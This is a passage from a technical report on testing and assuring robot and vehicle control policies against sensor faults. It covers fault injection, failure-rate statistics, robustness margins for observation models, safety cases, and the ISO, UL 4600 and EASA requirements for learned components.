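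Simulated sensors also tend to deliver readings on time, while real ones depend on cables, clocks and busy computers. *FaultGene* (2026) tests driving software with hardware in the loop, where real equipment runs against a simulated road, so engineers can study timing faults without risking a real crash. It delays the timestamps of sensor readings and shifts the recorded positions of the sensors. If a delay is too long for the software to tolerate, the reading counts as lost. It also flips individual bits in the computer's processors, because a computing fault can corrupt readings from a healthy sensor.

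Tests on complete robots are still small. Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real WidowX arm putting a block in a bowl, with ten attempts per condition. It succeeded ten times with normal images, nine times with the scene camera blacked out and five times with it frozen. It failed every attempt with either fault in the wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera blacked out, the arm hit something it was not supposed to touch. The simulator had predicted that a frozen camera would push the joints closer to their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

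Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. In one condition, the robot lost all its camera images 10% of the times it planned new movements. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with working cameras and 2 of 30 with the interruptions. A second policy, trained with its most heavily used type of input randomly removed, succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts in each condition.

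The total was unchanged, but results differed between tasks. With interruptions, the second policy did better at unplugging a cable but worse at folding the towel and throwing away rubbish. Even with working cameras, it failed all five attempts to close the zipper, while the ordinary policy succeeded in three. Five attempts per task are too few to measure these differences well, though the fall from 14 to 2 is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

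A third version removed a randomly chosen type of input during training instead of the most heavily used one. The resulting policy succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts with working cameras, so training on failures can badly damage normal performance. This version also lacked another part of the training method, which may explain some of the difference.

The experiment simulated camera failure by using software to set the camera data to zero. Training had done this in the same way, so the second policy had practised exactly this fault and needed no detector. A real camera that froze or sent a corrupted image would be a harder test.

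*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that researchers often have to limit hardware tests to between 10 and 60 trials. Lighting and wear change during the day, and an operator who hopes that one policy will win may set up its trials more carefully. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), researchers reduce both problems by running all the policies in random order for each starting arrangement, without the operator knowing which one is running. *RoboArena* (2025) extends blind comparison to many institutions. It combines many head-to-head comparisons from different scenes, because recreating identical conditions everywhere is very difficult.

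### A fair comparison of two approaches

In a conventional pipeline, a program checks the format of the readings, finds faulty sensors and repairs their values before an ordinary network receives them. A fair comparison with a permutation-invariant policy needs four versions of the controller, because both the ordinary network and the invariant one should be tested with and without this program. Comparing only the invariant network alone with the full pipeline would not show whether a difference came from the network or from the program.

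All four versions should have the same sensors, task and training budget. The budget should include the data and computing time used to set the detector's thresholds. Both networks should also train with the same sensors missing, because otherwise the test would partly measure the benefit of that training.

Someone outside both teams should choose the faults and keep them secret until the designs are final. The table lists six suggested conditions, with examples from the pole on the cart.

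| Condition | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Normal balancing | Normal performance and false alarms |
| Healthy sensors, new situation | A hard push | Whether the detector rejects correct readings |
| Format change with a correct description | A new gyroscope, correctly listed as using degrees | Whether each system can use the description |
| Format change without one | Crossed sine and cosine cables | Recovery without human help |
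| Sensor fault | A frozen sine | Protection against wrong readings |
| Fault and format change together | Crossed cables, then a frozen sine | Whether one problem hides the other |

The last four conditions should begin before the run in some tests and partway through in others, and each needs several severities and durations. The second condition is easy to forget, but it would have exposed the rule that made ispace's first lander ignore a correct altitude.

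Fault-diagnosis researchers have run similar contests for years. In 2009, NASA scored competing programs on missed faults, false alarms, speed and whether they named the right component. Pill, Jung and colleagues revived the competition in 2025 with three problems that share a code structure and have similar scoring. In one, programs have to find faults in a car engine's air supply quickly without flagging a healthy part, according to *Welcome to the DX2025 Benchmarks homepage*. These contests score the diagnosis, so a comparison of controllers would also have to score what the machine does.

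Detection time is difficult to compare because an invariant policy never raises an alarm. Recovery time can be measured for all four versions, from the start of the problem until the machine is back within its normal range of movement. For the pole, that could be the time until its angle stays within the range seen in healthy runs. Detection time can be a separate score for the versions with a detector. The test should also record whether the system reports the problem, because a mechanic has no reason to fix a crossed cable if the policy adapts to it silently.

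Tests also have to count false alarms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes tests on real robots in which some detectors flagged most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones. The detectors' thresholds came only from successful runs in familiar conditions. Such a detector would be useless even though it would catch almost every failure. The invariant network's warm-up period would lower its score in tests where nothing changes.

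Reports should give success, harm and recovery time separately for each condition, and show the worst condition as prominently as the average. Suppose researchers test two versions of a controller on the same cases, and in a fifth of those cases one version succeeds and the other fails, as in MolmoAct2's results. They would then need about 620 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate. With 30 cases on a real robot, the outcomes would differ in only about six, and all six would have to favour the same version for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

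## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Safety claims usually concern events that are far too rare to measure with a few hundred test cases, such as one harmful failure in a million hours. Engineers can instead count failures over a much longer period, prove a limit on how much wrong readings can affect the policy, or write a structured argument that combines tests and proofs with other evidence.

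### Counting failure-free hours

The program that diagnosed faulty sensors on the simulated Go2 robot raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes. That doesn't make its false alarm rate zero. If the chance of a false alarm in each episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

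(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley published in 1983, according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 64 trials with no failures, it puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 4.7%. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 5.7%.

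The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ.

| Claimed limit | Failure-free hours needed | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
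| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

One failure raises the hours required in the middle row from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The A330 and A340 had one dive caused by bad angle-of-attack data in 28 million hours, which supports an upper limit of about one per 6 million hours. Airbus had estimated less than one per billion hours, which no airline fleet could have confirmed by counting dives.

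The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of use. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, 3 million failure-free hours include only 30,000 in fog, and the failure rate in fog could be as high as one in 10,000 hours. Changing the policy's weights or a sensor may change the failure rate, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours has to restart after either change.

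Earlier experience can shorten the test if it is relevant. Bayesian statistics combines new results with a prior, a description of what engineers believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for priors that use all the available information, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. For the 64 episodes, a prior that treats every false alarm rate as equally likely gives an upper limit of 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives about 3%. If a nearly identical detector had already gone 300 episodes without a false alarm, pooling the results would lower the 4.5% limit to 0.8%, but this is valid only if the two detectors behave alike.

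Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating a cautious upper limit as the best estimate. An engineer who did so might reject a new detector with no false alarms in 64 episodes and keep an old one with 20 in 1,000, only because the old one had been tested more.

### Fault coverage

Waiting for rare faults to occur by themselves is slow. Engineers can instead estimate how often each fault occurs and then inject it many times to measure fault coverage, the probability that the system handles it safely. The rate of harmful failures is

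H = Σᵢ λᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) × sᵢ,

where λᵢ is the rate of fault i, cᵢ is its coverage, and sᵢ is the probability that the fault causes harm if the system doesn't handle it. The table gives invented figures for a position sensor on a mobile robot, with rates per million hours.

| Fault | Faults | Coverage | Chance of harm if not handled | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal stops | 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.05 |
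| Reading freezes | 10 | 60% | 50% | 2 |
| Reading drifts | 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Total | 130 | | | 2.25 |

Freezes make up 8% of the faults but cause 89% of the harmful failures, because the software often fails to notice them. A better sensor with half as many faults of every kind would reduce total harmful failures from 2.25 to about 1.1. Keeping the old sensor and adding a check that raises the coverage of freezes to 96% would reduce them to 0.45. Matching that with hardware alone would require a sensor that fails one-fifth as often. The check raises average coverage only from 95% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to the benefit.

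Coverage is also much easier to test than the final rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating 96% coverage of freezes takes about 75 injected freezes in a row with no failure. Confirming a total rate of 0.45 failures per million hours by counting would take nearly 7 million failure-free hours. Relying on coverage tests also requires that the fault rates come from records of real sensors and that the injected freezes resemble real ones in timing and duration.

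The formula also leaves out harm caused by the fault handling itself. If the new check raised 100 false alarms per million hours and 1% of them caused harm, it would add one harmful failure per million hours. The total would be 1.45, which is worse than with the better sensor and no check.

Factory machinery designers use a related quantity called diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a machine's checks detect. A draft technical report from the international standards body ISO (2025) covers how to calculate dangerous failure rates from diagnostic coverage with Markov models, which track how a machine moves between conditions such as working, faulty but undetected, and stopped. This calculation can include common causes, which the simple sum omits because it treats each fault separately. But detecting a fault is only part of handling it, as the crash of Air France flight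 447 showed.

### Why a list of faults gives no failure rate

A constructed fault list doesn't show how often each fault occurs in use, so the percentage of faults a robot handles in testing depends on the mix researchers choose. If they injected 100 of each fault in the table, the robot would handle about 83% of them. If they injected only freezes, it would handle 60%. In use it would handle 95%, because most real faults would be lost signals. None of these percentages shows how many harmful failures to expect in a million hours.

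The sum also omits any fault that nobody listed. The A330's safety analysis, for example, left out the repeated spikes that occurred on Qantas 72, which effectively gave them a rate of zero. Fault injection can show that a system handles a known fault badly, which is often enough reason to change the design, but it can't show that the list of faults is complete.

### The largest tolerable change in the observations

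A mathematical guarantee can cover more cases than anyone could test. Kraske and colleagues posed the Policy Observation Robustness Problem in April 2026: how much can the observation model O change before a given policy's expected score falls too far? If V(O) is that expected score, or value, and Δ is the largest acceptable loss, the answer is

δ* = max { δ : V(O) − V(O′) ≤ Δ for every O′ within δ of O }.

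"Within δ" means that no observation's probability changes by more than δ. The policy stays fixed, so an engineer can apply the analysis to an existing policy, however it was designed.

Consider a robot with only two possible states, a clear path and a blocked one, and a sensor that identifies either correctly 95% of the time. The path is clear 90% of the time. The policy drives when the sensor reports "clear" and stops when it reports "blocked". Driving on a clear path scores 1, driving into an obstacle scores −10, and stopping scores 0. If the sensor's accuracy falls by δ in both states, the value is

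V = 0.9 × (0.95 − δ) × 1 + 0.1 × (0.05 + δ) × (−10) = 0.805 − 1.9δ.

If the designer can accept a loss of 0.19, then δ* = 0.1, and the policy meets its threshold as long as the sensor is right at least 85% of the time. Swapping the two labels would lower the accuracy from 95% to 5%, even though the sensor works as well as before. That is a change of 0.9, nine times the margin.

In longer tasks, it matters whether the errors can depend on what happened before. Kraske and colleagues define a "sticky" variant, in which the changed probabilities depend only on the current state and the last action, and a "non-sticky" variant, in which they can also depend on the history. A frozen sensor belongs in the non-sticky variant.

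In one example, a rover checks the size and then the texture of some sand. It can cross large, smooth sand or small, angular sand, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. If the sand is large and angular, the worst texture reading after a correct reading of "large" is "smooth", which is wrong, but the worst after a wrong reading of "small" is "angular", which is correct. The probabilities of texture errors must be the same in both cases in the sticky variant, but can differ in the non-sticky one. The margin for a 10% loss of value is therefore slightly smaller in the non-sticky variant (0.1006) than in the sticky one (0.1078). A margin calculated for the non-sticky variant is always safe for the sticky one.

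### Searching for the margin

The Robust Interval Search algorithm works because allowing larger errors can never improve the worst case. It starts with the range from 0 to 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the margin, δ*. About 24 halvings determine δ* to within one ten-millionth.

For each δ it tries, the algorithm has to find the worst observation model. It treats the policy as a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory states, an action for each, and a rule for changing state after an observation. Kraske and colleagues prove that in the non-sticky variant, the algorithm only needs to consider errors that depend on the policy's current memory state, even though errors could depend on infinitely many histories. It can then work backwards through the task, choosing the most harmful allowed probabilities at every step, and the computing time grows only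 polynomially with the size of the problem. In the sticky variant, one choice affects many steps, and the computing time may grow exponentially.

The largest non-sticky test was a simulated rover that collects rock samples. It had 16,385 world states, or about 1.5 million combinations once the algorithm included the policy's memory and separated movement from observation. The calculation took 31 minutes on a desktop computer. A smaller version with 6,273 world states took about six minutes in the non-sticky variant. The sticky variant took three and a half hours, even though it covered only 35 steps. On another test problem, the sticky calculation ran out of memory with 14 world states.

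The margins varied widely between tasks. In the Tiger problem, where a person listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors, the probabilities could change by only 0.0031 before the value fell by 5%. For the rock-sampling rover on a five-by-five grid, they could change by 0.14 before the same loss, and even the worst errors possible in the model reduced the value by only 35%. A designer therefore can't take a margin from one task and apply it to another.

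The method can also help an engineer choose between policies. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one for a machine with 99% accuracy and one for a machine with about 90% accuracy. Both initially accepted about one failing part in 100. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerated far more measurement error, which would be a good reason to choose it if the sensors were likely to deteriorate.

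The method excludes any reading with zero probability in the original model, so if the robot's model allows only "clear" and "blocked", the margin does not cover a sensor that goes silent. The method also needs a finite set of states and observations. A camera image has far too many possible values, so engineers would first have to reduce it to a few categories and estimate how often each one is wrong.

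### Why a bound on value is not a bound on harm

In the two-state example, the policy still meets its threshold when the sensor's accuracy falls to 85%. But in 1,000 decisions, 100 of them with a blocked path, collisions rise from 5 to 15. The guarantee allows this increase because the score also counts all the times the robot drove safely.

Two observation models can also have almost the same value and very different consequences:

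| Sensor accuracy on a clear / blocked path | Value | Collisions per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 95% | 0.805 | 5 |
| 85% / 95% | 0.715 | 5 |
| 95% / 85% | 0.705 | 15 |

In the second row, the robot mostly loses time by stopping unnecessarily, while in the third it hits things. In a similar case from the rover study, the designers accept a 20% loss of value and get a margin of 0.2. The additional errors made the rover choose the longer route more often on passable sand, where it still arrived, and drive in and get stuck more often on impassable sand. Most of the 20% average loss came from the cases with impassable sand.

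One remedy is to score only the harm. Suppose a collision scores −1 and ends the run, and nothing else affects the score. The expected total score is then minus the probability of a collision, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. This works only if future harm counts as much as present harm, whereas many training methods discount it. The bound on lost reward for policies that act when readings are missing also limits harm only if the reward measures harm. Even a correct bound on the probability of a collision doesn't limit how severe the collision is.

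### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For the mobile robot, the main claim might be that it causes fewer than one harmful failure in a million hours. Separate supporting claims would cover fault rates, fault coverage, false alarms and the accuracy of the sensor descriptions, each with its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument, such as whether the injected freezes resembled real ones.

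The American standard UL 4600 applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Each clause comes with prompts that range from mandatory to recommended (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). The standard does not prescribe a technology, so a manufacturer could in principle use any of the five approaches to sensor faults, or several together.

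This flexibility makes the quality of the argument very important. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report records how far a company has met the standard's requirements but does not reproduce the safety case. Outsiders who see only the report therefore can't check the evidence.

A safety case can also rule out some harms regardless of the average. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) argues that an acceptable vehicle must meet every safety constraint, including constraints on who bears the risk, and that lower total risk is not enough. By that standard, a car that halved crashes overall but hit more pedestrians in fog could still be unacceptable.

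After deployment, engineers can compare the number of incidents with the rate the safety case allowed. Koopman's blog on autonomous-vehicle safety explains that one incident doesn't necessarily disprove a safety case, because it may be a rare event that the case allowed for. Suppose the case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km and the fleet has driven 50 million km. At that rate, there is a 39% chance of at least one incident by then, so one would be weak evidence against the case. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so three would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher than the case allows.

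### What standards require for degraded sensors

Car-safety standards divide sensor problems by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops responding, where the car must detect the fault and reach a safe state (Visage Technologies' *What ISO/PAS 8800 Means for AI Safety in Autonomous Industrial Vehicles* gives this example). ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by performance limits or an incomplete specification when nothing has broken. A lidar whose range shrinks in fog would be an example.

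ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of training data that lack a certain animal because the specification was incomplete. Training data without examples of frozen cameras could be a similar gap. A frozen camera can therefore fall under ISO 26262, because the camera failed, and also under ISO 21448, because the policy never learned how to respond. A company that gave each standard to a different team could easily miss the connection.

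The scope of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) relates a vehicle's operation to its current condition and its ability to sense its surroundings. A safety case for a car with a damaged radar therefore has to address what the car can still do safely.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most specific guidance on bad inputs. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) starts from the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the learned component. It names sensor failure as one reason inputs can leave that domain. EASA expects applicants to monitor for such inputs and provide functions that keep the system safe when they occur. Camera images are too complex for simple range checks, so EASA suggests a program that recognises unfamiliar data.

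EASA also wants applicants to estimate how likely each type of failure is in the learned component. For ordinary software, aviation engineers rely on a strict development process instead of calculating such probabilities. Statistical theory can put an upper bound on a network's error on new data, but EASA notes that these bounds apply to the average error. For example, a network with an average error rate of 1% could be perfect in normal light and wrong 20% of the time in glare, if glare affects 5% of its images. EASA therefore suggests, among other steps, finding the parts of the domain where errors are unusually common.

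If applicants use duplicate components for reliability, they should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. EASA currently accepts machine learning only below the two highest assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. It would therefore not accept a learned policy with sole control of an airliner's elevators.

Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the policies tested for sensor faults. EASA (2026) added it in Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. Formal rules are also still being developed. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA published draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based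 Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for defining the design domain, so engineers have considerable freedom in the meantime.

### Changing a sensor after approval

These standards and guidelines treat safety as something to maintain throughout a system's life. According to All About Industries' *Creating Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires continued monitoring and controlled updates while the system is in use. EASA asks applicants to record data in service and set thresholds for detecting when a design assumption no longer holds. Its September 2026 summary of its approach also lists change management and configuration control, the practice of tracking exactly which hardware and software are in use (EASA, 2026).

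EU law requires providers of air traffic systems to assess a change to the system before using it. Providers of supporting services, such as navigation signals, must show that the changed system will behave as specified and "will continue to behave only as specified". A rule like this would probably cover a new sensor format if the software relied on it.

For other machines, the safety argument covers a defined range of inputs. Any change that moves the readings outside that range removes the support for part of the argument, so that part needs new evidence. How much an engineer has to retest depends on the change and on how the system handles it. The following table applies this reasoning to the earlier examples.

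| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Fresh evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same gyroscope reports in degrees, and a program converts them | Policy tests, fault rates | End-to-end test of the conversion |
| A different model of gyroscope | Policy tests, if its noise and delay are within the tested range | Conversion, fault rates and fault coverage |
| Sine and cosine cables crossed, with a permutation-invariant policy | Proof of invariance | Recovery time, and whether the fault detector rejects healthy channels |
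| A camera moved outside the tested positions | Fault rates, if the new place is no hotter or dirtier | Calibration and policy tests from the new position |
| A radar removed | Fault rates of the remaining sensors | Policy tests without it, and coverage of faults that the radar used to reveal |

Even replacing a sensor with one of the same type requires some evidence that the system is still safe. The replacement vane on the Lion Air 737 MAX was faulty even though the sensor format had not changed. Under EASA's guidance, maintenance organisations should qualify and calibrate new equipment before use.
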